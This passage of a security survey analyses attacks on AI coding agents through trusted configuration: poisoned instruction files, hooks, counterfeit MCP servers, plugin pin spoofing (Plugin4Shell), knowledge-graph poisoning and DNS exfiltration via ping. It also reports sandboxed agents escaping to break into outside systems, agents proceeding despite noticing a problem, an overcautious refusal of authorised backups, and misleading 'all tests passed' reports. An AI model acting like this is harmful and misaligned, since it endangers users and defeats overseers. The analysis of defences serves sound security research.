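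The difficulty for this position is that a correct policy can be hard to write. A monitor enforces whatever rules it has, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that its guarantees depend on a correct policy and an intact trusted base. If an agent is told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, the policy is easy to write because the agent only needs permission to open that issue and use the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs different permissions, and the issue's untrusted text may already be in its context when the system works out what they should be. A policy for "Set up this project" is even harder to write, because that request could justify almost any permission.

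### The model should be more sceptical

A permission rule can block or allow uploads, but it can't distinguish a backup from a theft. A model can at least take the purpose of an instruction into account, even when the instruction is in a file that no rule covers. In the tests by Gadgil and colleagues, neither of the two stronger models ever wrote the code that would print the user's private key. Better training might extend that kind of resistance to less obvious attacks.

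Plaskett found some support for this in limited testing. Models often recognised a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a machine, when it was written as a readable script. Disguising the code made them more likely to refuse. But when the same functionality was in a compiled program that looked like part of the project's build, the agent ran it without objection. Plaskett concludes that refusals make an attack harder but are not "a hard security boundary", and that the harness has to protect the user when the model requests something dangerous.

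Recognising a problem may not stop an agent from acting. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported that some coding agents noted in their reasoning that there was a problem with a file edit but went ahead anyway. Vendors disagreed on whether this was a flaw. Three fixed it, while Anthropic called it outside its threat model and later said it had added a warning before receiving the report.

There may be a more direct way to make a model sceptical. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger et al., 2026) looked for an internal representation of trust in six open-weight models, defining trust as acting on a claim that the model can't verify. Each of its 2,000 training and test conversations ended with two possible replies, both helpful, but only one relied on the user's unverified claim.

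From these pairs they learned a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes text. They could then push the activations along that direction without retraining the model:

*h*ₗ ← *h*ₗ + *α* *v*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the activation at layer *l*, *v*ₗ is the learned direction for that layer, and *α* sets the strength and sign of the shift. A negative *α* makes the model rely less on what it is told.

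On AgentDojo, the benchmark of ordinary prompt injections, setting *α* to −2 cut the attack success rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. In one example, the less trusting model ignored a payment instruction hidden in a bank transaction and still answered the user's question about their spending. These results are good evidence that susceptibility depends on something inside the model that developers can adjust.

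The protection came from lowering trust in tool outputs. When Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust only in the user's messages, attacks succeeded as often as before. They suggest setting trust separately for each source, for example high for a verified user and low for web content.

They didn't test configuration files, which would be a harder case. Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message, so lowering trust in tool outputs wouldn't affect it, and lowering trust in all user messages would also lower trust in the programmer's own requests. The harness would have to mark which words came from the file and, ideally, who wrote them. So even this fix, which is made inside the language model, depends partly on the trust model.

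### A convention that no vendor owns

Folder trust came from code editors, and Help Net Security says command-line agents inherited it. After finding the same behaviour in four of them, Adversa AI wrote that "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention". Part of its evidence is that by May 2026 Anthropic had fixed three flaws in six months that all involved dangerous settings in project files. Each fix dealt with the reported setting, and Adversa AI saw no sign of a wider review of what a project should be able to set.

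Plaskett noticed the pattern across a broader range of bugs. A flaw in one coding agent had often appeared in another because their developers had made similar design choices. A vendor that alone departs from the convention also takes a commercial risk, because extra prompts annoy users and a rival's product may not show them.

Skills are a useful test of this position because they have a written specification. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li and colleagues separate faults in the specification, which affect every product that follows it, from faults that a single product can have or avoid. Of the 19 threats they describe, seven come from the specification, six from choices it leaves to each product, and six from how people distribute skills.

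One specification fault is that the standard lets a skill declare a list of tools but doesn't require a harness to do anything with the list. Claude Code uses the list when deciding whether to allow a tool, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. Both comply with the standard, so a user can't tell from the list what the skill will be able to do.

By contrast, Li and colleagues treat CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 as defects in Claude Code. The skills standard doesn't specify where an agent should keep its settings or when it should trust them. Anthropic fixed both flaws by itself.

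The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, maintains one part of the convention, the skills standard. It could change the standard, for example by tying a user's approval to a skill's contents. According to Li and colleagues, five of the seven threats that come from the specification need a change of this kind. Folder trust seems to have no comparable standard or maintainer.

The lack of an owner explains why the same weakness keeps appearing, but a vendor can still do better. Gemini CLI, for example, already listed a project's servers in its prompt when the others didn't.

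### Two thought experiments: the author's analysis

The two positions are easier to compare if we imagine making either the trust model or the agent's reasoning perfect and leaving the other unchanged. Neither experiment is possible in practice, and the expected results are based on how the attacks work rather than on measurements.

First, suppose the trust model stays as it is today but the agent reasons flawlessly. It never mistakes data for instructions and draws every conclusion that its information supports, but it still can't know facts that it has no way to find out.

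Model-free attacks survive untouched, because the harness doesn't consult the model.

An agent that reasons flawlessly follows poisoned instructions only when their harm is hidden from it. It refuses to send away a private key, and it reads scripts before running them, so it notices when an "integrity check" deletes files. But it can't tell whether a "central server" belongs to the user's company if nothing it can access shows who owns the address. It can ask the user, who may not know either.

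Most mixed attacks fail because the reasoner won't copy a stranger's instruction into a settings file. Some succeed when the harness, rather than the reasoner, moves the text, as Claude Code did when it put commit messages in the system role. The reasoner then receives the text with a false label. An attack that uses a counterfeit MCP server can also succeed if the user asks for the server and nothing available to the agent shows that it is fake.

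Now suppose today's models run in a harness with an ideal trust model. The harness correctly identifies which account wrote each piece of configuration. The user has understood and approved what each account may do, and nothing outside that approval takes effect. The harness can't determine anyone's intentions or detect whether a thief is using an account.

Model-free attacks by strangers fail, whether they arrive in an archive or on a pull request's branch. The same attack still works if it comes from a maintainer's stolen account, because the user has good reason to let that maintainer change the project's hooks. Miasma spread this way, using stolen credentials. Li and colleagues describe the equivalent for skills, in which a hijacked repository delivers the attack as a routine update to people who already trust it. Asking users to approve every change would help only if they could recognise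 the hostile one.

A stranger's instruction file no longer has authority, so it becomes an ordinary prompt injection. Today's models may still sometimes follow it, but they can take only the actions that the user has allowed. However, instructions from a maintainer's hijacked account still have authority.

Mixed attacks fail unless the user approves the change, as someone installing a convincing counterfeit server probably would.

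| Class of attack | Flawless reasoner, today's trust model | Today's models, ideal trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Survives | Fails for strangers; survives through a hijacked maintainer |
| Poisoned instructions | Survives if the harm depends on facts the model can't find out | A stranger's file becomes an ordinary prompt injection; a hijacked maintainer's survives |
| Mixed | Mostly fails, unless the harness moves the text or the user asks for the hostile change | Fails unless the user approves the change |

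An ideal trust model would have to cover much more than the files in a project. Li and colleagues recount a case from June 2026 in which researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents with a skill whose own files were harmless. The skill sent agents to an outside documentation page, where the researchers put hostile instructions after the skill had passed review. A check of the skill's files would have found no change. The ideal trust model would stop this attack only by treating the page as a separate source with its own author.

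The flaw lies more in the trust model than in the agent's reasoning. Even perfect reasoning would not stop model-free attacks, which made up most of Miasma's launchers. An ideal trust model would prevent most of what a stranger can do in all three classes of attack. Defenders of the current boundary are right that a clearer prompt may make no difference in one remaining case, when an attacker has taken over an account that the user sensibly trusts.

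Even a perfect trust model and perfect reasoning would not stop every attack. A hijacked maintainer could still make a plausible change whose harm depends on a fact hidden from both the user and the model. Neither would have the information to reject it, so the only remaining protection is to limit the damage the change can do.

### Correct reasoning from a corrupted source

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real test of the first thought experiment. It studies agents that answer questions about software by querying a knowledge graph, a database of functions, packages and the links between them. The graph was in real use and had about 42 million entries.

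The researchers added three false entries to the graph, which showed a user's request passing through a function that cleaned it before it reached a database. Such a function would prevent SQL injection, but it didn't exist. Before the change, an agent said it couldn't confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it followed the false links, reasoned soundly from them, and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

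In a later test, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received similar false data and were asked whether SQL injection was mitigated. The models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials. This total includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that added caveats. If those six are not counted as acceptances, that model's acceptance rate falls to 80%.

When the researchers asked three of the models for a general security analysis instead, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. As with poisoned instructions, models also did much better when the content itself looked wrong. No model accepted entries with obviously suspicious names, and in a separate test, an attack using plainly insecure code succeeded in at most 20% of trials.

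GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the researchers pasted the data into a message, but accepted it in every trial when the data came from a tool. Whether a model accepts a claim can apparently depend on the channel through which it arrives.

The graph supplied facts rather than settings or instructions, and the attacker needed permission to write to it, so this was not a configuration-channel attack. It still shows what reasoning can and can't do when a trusted source contains false information. Without a human comparison, it doesn't show that models are more gullible than people. A security analyst who saw only the same entries might well have believed them.

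Stronger warnings in the system prompt had no measurable effect. The researchers told models to verify tool responses independently and to treat outside data as potentially compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. This is less surprising if the graph is the agent's only source, because the agent then has nothing to check it against.

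Giving agents a second source worked much better. With a tool that searched the source code, two of three models stopped accepting the false entry altogether, and the third accepted it in two of eight valid trials. The samples were small, and the code clearly contradicted the entry, so messier evidence might help less. Making the agents' connection to the graph read-only also prevented attackers from changing the graph through that connection, whichever model was in use.

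Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe the weakness as an architectural assumption rather than a flaw that a vendor can patch. The results mostly support this view, though the second source helped only because the models detected the contradiction and acted on it.

### The cost of scepticism

Scepticism also gives no protection when a model doubts clean data as often as poisoned data. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked three models to review their first answers and consider whether any of the data might be unreliable. Each model raised doubts equally often with poisoned and clean data: Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 96.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all of them.

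The models had become more suspicious but no better at telling true data from false. When the researchers instead named the false entry and asked whether an attacker could have planted it, the models caught it in 97% to 100% of trials with real tool use. But a defender would have to find the false entry before asking about it by name.

Steering can also make agents less useful. In the tests by Lasnier and colleagues, a moderate reduction in trust only slightly reduced most models' performance on harmless tasks. The stronger setting, which produced the 7.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, reduced performance more and could make agents overly cautious. An example of excessive caution with skills is Claude Opus 4.5's refusal to carry out backup steps that the user's policy had explicitly authorised.

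This kind of caution would undo much of the benefit of configuring a coding agent. If the agent questioned each build command in an instruction file, the team would have to explain them all again, and the questions would add to approval fatigue.

Agents also need to follow some instructions that they find while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising one issue, learns that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarise both. This is useful, even though text in the first issue changed what the agent did. They distinguish it from a harmful injection by where the text came from and how much it changed the task.

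They compare this with web browsers, which face a similar problem when a page loads code from another site. A browser can confine that code and check that a script hasn't changed since the page's developer approved it. Agents usually have no reliable record of where an instruction came from, and much of their protection against a bad one depends on the model's judgement. That judgement varies with the task. Zhu and colleagues found that the user's request affected how often an agent ran a poisoned file.

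A more discriminating agent would run the team's usual build commands but stop before running a line that a stranger had added to the same file to upload data to an unfamiliar server. The model can judge how unusual the upload is, but it needs information from the harness to know that a stranger wrote the line.

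## Which defences work when the trusted source itself is hostile?

Several defences against prompt injection track where text came from, classify an agent's sources as trusted or untrusted, and limit what the untrusted ones can make the agent do. This can work well if the sources are classified correctly, but a configuration-channel attack starts in a source classified as trusted.

### Defences that take the trusted list as sound

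*Trident* (2026) splits an agent into three language models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text. Another model reads that text but has no tools or permissions. A third writes the task's security policy using only trusted inputs. A reference monitor, which is ordinary software, checks everything the models produce.

Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email. The planner can ask whether the email contains an invoice and receive a yes or no, but it never sees the email's wording. Each answer uses up part of an influence budget *β*, measured in bits. Signals that an attacker could trigger, such as a refused action, use up a feedback budget *σ*. If the trusted inputs and the models' randomness stay fixed, the number *N* of different action sequences an attacker can choose between is limited:

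*N* ≤ 2^(*β* + *σ*)

With three yes-or-no answers and no feedback, the attacker can choose between at most eight outcomes. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this limit. On a new benchmark of 45 tasks, the system completed between 54% and 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a user reviewed the agent's requests.

Trident's proof assumes that "no attacker byte can influence" trusted inputs. An administrator can declare a whole source trusted, and its text then goes straight to the planner without using any of the budget. If the administrator does this for a project's `AGENTS.md`, a poisoned line reaches the planner in full, and the limit no longer applies because the attacker is writing an input that the proof treats as fixed. If the administrator leaves the file untrusted, the planner can't read the team's conventions. Trident would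 still block any action outside the administrator's policy, provided the project can't change that policy.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) instead learns what an agent normally does. It compares each proposed action, and the origin of each value in it, with earlier legitimate runs. It checks unclear cases against a list of known values from trusted sources, then uses a language model to judge the rest. On two benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs.

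Agent-Sentry assumes that attacker text can arrive only through tools on its untrusted list. In an email assistant, for example, incoming mail is untrusted but the contacts list is trusted. Since `CLAUDE.md` arrives in a user message, Agent-Sentry would presumably treat an upload address in that file as user-supplied. If the file was already poisoned when the defender recorded the legitimate runs, the upload would also look normal.

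These assumptions are reasonable for an email assistant, whose owner controls its configuration, but they don't hold for a coding agent that reads its configuration from a stranger's folder. Neither system would stop a session-start hook, because both check the agent's tool calls and the harness runs the hook without a tool call.

### Barring dangerous settings from projects

A vendor can make the harness ignore project settings that can start programs, send credentials or remove checks, and accept those settings only from the user or the user's organisation. Claude Code does this for its permissive mode. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex has refused since version 0.122.0 to load hooks or command rules from projects the user hasn't trusted. This restriction is weaker because it ends when the user accepts the trust prompt.

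A full ban on a setting stops model-free attacks that use it and mixed attacks that write it into a project file. The ban doesn't require the user to notice anything, and it works even against a hijacked maintainer, because nobody can turn the setting on from inside the project.

A ban on particular project settings doesn't stop poisoned instructions, or attacks through a setting the vendor overlooked. GitSpawn used Git's settings, which a ban limited to the agent's own files would not cover. A vendor can reduce the risk of oversights by reversing the default, so that a project can tighten the rules but can't loosen them without specific permission. This is less convenient, since each new team member would have to set up the shared hooks and servers personally.

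### Settings that an organisation controls

An organisation can make these decisions for all its developers. An administrator writes a managed settings file, deploys it to every machine and checks that it has taken effect. The file takes priority over settings at every other level, but Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* notes a few exceptions where a stricter value from a lower level still applies.

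PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes three switches that restrict what projects can do in Claude Code.

| Switch | Effect | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Only managed hooks | Blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins | Hooks in plugins that the organisation forces on |
| Only managed MCP servers | Applies only the organisation's list of allowed servers | A hostile new version of an allowed server |
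| Only managed permission rules | Ignores permission rules from users and projects | Anything the organisation's own rules allow |

Together these switches stop many model-free and mixed attacks. They don't cover instruction files or Git's own configuration, and an independent maintainer such as icflorescu has no administrator to set them.

The switch for permission rules can also remove useful protection, because it disables a project's prohibitions as well as its approvals. A team's rule that keeps the agent away from password files stops working unless the administrator copies it. Administrators also have to keep the lists current, and developers have to wait for them to do so.

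GitHub added a related control in November 2026. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that enterprise administrators can now require Copilot's skills, agents, hooks, MCP servers and extensions to come from plugins, installable packages of such components. An organisation then has fewer places to check, but it relies more on the plugins being what the reviewers approved.

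### Separate consent for each program

With separate consent, the harness finds every program that a project's configuration would start, shows the user each full command, and starts only the ones the user approves. Users can then refuse one suspicious server and still use the agent.

An approval prompt stops a stranger's model-free attack if the user recognises that something is wrong, and it gives the user a chance to catch a server added by a mixed attack. It doesn't cover programs that the harness runs without asking, such as the local MCP servers in Datadog's Codex test. It also helps little when a changed `PATH` makes a familiar command run the attacker's program, or when a hijacked maintainer adds a plausible tool.

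The main drawback is more approval prompts, which again raises OpenAI's concern about approval fatigue. In unattended runs nobody is there to answer a prompt, so a build pipeline would need a list of approved programs stored where a pull request can't change it.

### Approval tied to a hash

Consent is more useful if it expires when the program changes. A harness can enforce this by storing a hash, or fingerprint, of what the user approved. Codex has hashed hook definitions since version 0.129.0.

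Suppose a project defines a hook that runs the script `check.sh` at the start of each session. Let *d* be the hook's definition, which includes the command, and *H* the hash function.

1. **Approval.** Codex shows the user the definition. The user approves it, and Codex stores *h* = *H*(*d*).
2. **An ordinary session.** Codex calculates *H*(*d*) again. It equals *h*, so the hook runs.
3. **A changed hook.** An attacker edits the definition to run a different program, which produces a new definition *d*′. Now *H*(*d*′) ≠ *h*. As OpenAI documents, Codex marks the hook for review and skips it until the user approves the new version.
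4. **A changed script.** An attacker leaves the definition alone and edits the contents of `check.sh`. The definition is still *d*, so its hash still equals *h*, and Codex runs the attacker's script without asking.

The hash therefore stops attacks that change which command runs, even from a maintainer's hijacked account, as long as the user refuses the new definition. Datadog Security Labs points out that it doesn't stop attacks on the files the command uses.

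Codex could hash the script too, but the script may call other scripts or load outside packages. A hook that runs the project's tests depends on most of the project, so a hash covering all those files would require a new approval after almost every edit. Teams can reduce the problem by having hooks call a self-contained program stored outside the project, where a pull request can't change it.

Hash approval can also disable hooks that people rely on. Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running* describes a session-start hook that the Codex desktop app silently skipped, even though the user had trusted the project. The user had to open the command-line version, approve the hook there and restart the app. Aident warns against using Codex's option to bypass hook review as a permanent fix. Skipping a hook without telling the user is itself a security problem, because that hook might be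 one that blocks dangerous commands.

### Pinned versions and Plugin4Shell

Pinning a package or plugin to one reviewed version would close the gap that Kapner and colleagues found in many public projects' MCP declarations. But pinning works only if the agent checks that it received the version it asked for.

In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four major coding agents didn't check plugins against the Git commits that a marketplace, or catalogue, had pinned them to. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents, so an agent can use the hash both to find the commit and to check that it has the right contents. The four agents used it only to find the commit.

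The attack has three steps:

1. A reviewer approves a plugin, and the marketplace records the hash of that commit.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name is the same 40 characters. The attacker puts different code in the branch and makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent asks Git for that name. Git chooses the branch over the commit, and the agent reports that it installed the pinned version.

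Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but then selected it by a different name, which an attacker could also give to a branch. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the victim didn't have to do anything (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

In an article also called *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) describes the fix as one line of code that makes the agent check, after selecting the commit, which commit is actually in the folder and stop unless it matches the pin. The table shows what Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) could confirm on 27 September.

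| Agent | Status | Public record of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released in June | Release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | Changelog lists a check on plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | None found |
| Gemini CLI | Google does not plan a fix, because it is retiring the product for most users | None |

AIR's claim that the flaw affected millions of agents needs some qualification. AIR says a marketplace could block the branch attack by accepting only hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. An attacker would therefore need to control a plugin hosted elsewhere, except in the Gemini CLI version of the attack. AIR also sells its own plugin marketplace. But AIR is right that the proper fix belongs in the agent, because the agent turns the pin into files on the user's machine.

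A verified pin blocks later changes to a plugin, including its hooks and the text of its skills, even if an attacker takes over the author's account. It doesn't help if the reviewed version was already hostile, or if the attacker can edit the pin. It also doesn't cover material that the plugin fetches while running. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a plugin that pins the address of a remote MCP server. Changing what that server returns "requires no commit, passes no review". Pinning also delays security fixes, because someone has to review each new version and update the pin.

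### Disposable environments without credentials

Isolation is meant for cases where every earlier check has failed. The user creates a temporary container or virtual machine, copies the project into it, and starts the agent there without long-lived passwords or keys. Afterwards, the user inspects the changes, copies out the ones they want, and deletes the environment. Datadog Security Labs recommends this for unfamiliar projects, even if a quick review finds nothing suspicious.

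Keeping keys out of the agent's environment doesn't stop a hostile hook or instruction from running, but it does stop it from stealing them. This protects against all three classes of attack, and against a hijacked maintainer whose change nobody could have recognised as hostile.

An isolated environment doesn't protect the work done inside it. An attacker can insert a weakness into the code that the user copies out, or a hostile setting that takes effect when the user opens the project on their normal machine. The environment also has to be properly separate from everything else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident, involving no outside attacker, in which OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes during internal tests but shared a service for downloading packages. The agents used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging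 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

Withholding credentials from an agent hinders some tasks more than others. The agent may need no credentials to fix a bug in an open-source library, but it needs them to deploy an application. A temporary key that works for only one service would limit the damage, though an attacker could still misuse that service until the key expires.

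### Checking each system call

A defence can also examine what programs do, regardless of how the agent or the configuration describes them. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, use the network or start other programs.

In one test, an agent's `validate_patch` tool validates the patch as advertised but also deletes a system file that stores group passwords. The tool call and its result look ordinary to a defence that reads only the conversation. Another defence, AgentSentinel, detected the deletion and killed the process, but only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer paused the deletion before it happened, blocked it, and let the agent finish its task.

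AgentBouncer settles routine requests with fixed rules. For the others, a language model judges how necessary the action is for the user's task and how safe it is. The less necessary the action seems, the more certain the model must be that it's safe. AgentBouncer saves each decision to avoid judging the same request twice.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them: prompt injection, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and poisoned tests in the project. Without a defence, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded. With the AgentBouncer defence, 36 (10.6%) succeeded. AgentBouncer had no apparent effect on the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed (72.9% with it, 71.5% without), but each task took 47 seconds longer and cost about a third of a cent more. Only one of the six other defences they tested stopped a similar share of attacks,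 and it cut the share of completed tasks by more than 70 percentage points.

These results are strong, particularly for malicious scripts and tests, which can run without the model reading them. But Joos and Pradel assume that the harness comes from a trusted vendor and works as intended, and AgentBouncer checks only what happens while the agent is using a tool. A hook or MCP server that starts before the first prompt would need a separate defence. The attacks were also designed to cause recognisable harm, such as deleting system files or giving an outsider control of the machine. A model judging an upload to a "central server" would have no more information than the agent about who owns that server.

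### Written rules and enforced limits

Many teams write security rules in the instruction file. This defence is poorly suited to a hostile trusted source, because an attacker who can write to the file can delete the rules. The rules might still help against attacks from elsewhere.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested one 278-word rules file on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (using a DeepSeek model). He published his hypotheses and analysis code before the main run. The agents worked on up to 20 small projects, some with the rules file, some with no file and some with a neutral file of the same length. He scored their code with tests they couldn't see.

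Three of the agents also had opportunities to break the rules by using a blocked service through an old route, taking a destructive shortcut, obeying a planted instruction or installing a planted package. Dhuri switched off the products' own permission prompts and put a gate in front of the test service. The gate was a filter with no language model in it that blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

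| Measure | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden request at the three service boundaries | 3 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Was the gate in place? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden tests passed by Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |

The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests that reached it, all from OpenCode. This is good evidence that the gate worked, but Dhuri knew in advance which routes to block, and a real administrator might not.

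The experiment can't show whether the written rules worked. The difference between three runs and two is far too small, and a mistake in Dhuri's script left the gate in place for every service run in both the rules-file and no-file groups, so he couldn't measure what either group would have done without it. The experiment settled none of his four hypotheses about the boundaries. One smaller result suggests that the rules had an effect. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found, but in the five runs with the file, the token never reached the service. The paper's title is a fair warning about relying on written rules, but the data don't show that such rules are useless.

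The file also didn't reduce bugs, because there were none in any of the runs. Dhuri's automatic checks flagged 31 possible bugs, and all were false alarms.

The clearest effect was harmful and came from two rules that conflicted on some tasks. One was to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the other was to do exactly what the task asked. Codex added the safeguard and failed many of the hidden tests, which followed the task. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that it had finished and that all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests did. These reports weren't necessarily false, because Codex's own tests had passed. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

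Dhuri also found that credentials can easily get into an isolated environment. He ran the agents in containers with restricted network access, but his software left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment. One OpenCode run listed its environment and printed them all.

### Five principles and three open problems

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the May 2026 paper that argued for treating the model as untrusted, examines eleven real attacks on agents and relates them to five established security principles. The table shows how many of the attacks violated each principle. The last column is this author's interpretation of how the principle applies to a project's configuration.

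| Principle | Attacks | What it would require of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: grant only the access a task needs | 6 | A server that searches documentation can't read login keys |
| Tamper resistance: protect the parts that enforce security | 2 | The agent can't change its own permissions or hooks |
| Complete mediation: check every request | 3 | Programs started by hooks or Git pass the same checks as the model's commands |
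| Secure information flow: control where data can go | 11 | A secret that the agent reads can't leave through an unrelated connection |
| Human weak link: allow for people's mistakes | 2 | A trust prompt shows the full command and defaults to refusal |

One of the attacks shows why a list of permitted commands isn't enough. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran `ping`, which tests a network connection, without asking. Hidden instructions in a code file made the agent put secrets into the name of the server to ping. `ping` looks up a named server's address before contacting it, and that lookup carried the secrets to the attacker. The agent had more access than its task required, and nothing tracked where the secrets went.

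All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, but only two involved tampering with a trusted component, the weakness closest to a configuration-channel attack. The researchers chose the cases as representative examples, so these counts don't show how common each failure is.

Applying these principles to agents leaves three problems unsolved. Nobody has built a language model that provably separates instructions from data. Even if someone did, agents would still need to follow some of the instructions they find, and false data could still mislead them.

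Security policies are also hard to derive from ordinary language. A user may ask an agent not to share anything "sensitive", but what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. A language model can translate the request into formal rules, but nobody can yet guarantee that the translation is correct. Trident limits the damage from a bad translation by having an administrator set bounds that the policy-writing model can't exceed.

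The remaining problem is tracking information through the model. Conventional software can label data as secret or untrusted and keep the label attached as the data moves. A language model mixes everything in its input, so the only safe assumption is that its output must carry every label attached to the input. After a few steps, all the data carries every label and the labels become useless. Trident avoids this by limiting how much information the planner can get from untrusted text, which is also why its planner can't simply read a stranger's `AGENTS.md`.

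Better records of who wrote each piece of configuration would help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signed change from a known maintainer might justify looser restrictions than an anonymous one. But it cautions that authentication "establishes origin rather than safety or correctness", and someone who stole the maintainer's signing key could produce a valid signature. A signed change that would read a key or contact a new server should therefore face the same checks as any other.
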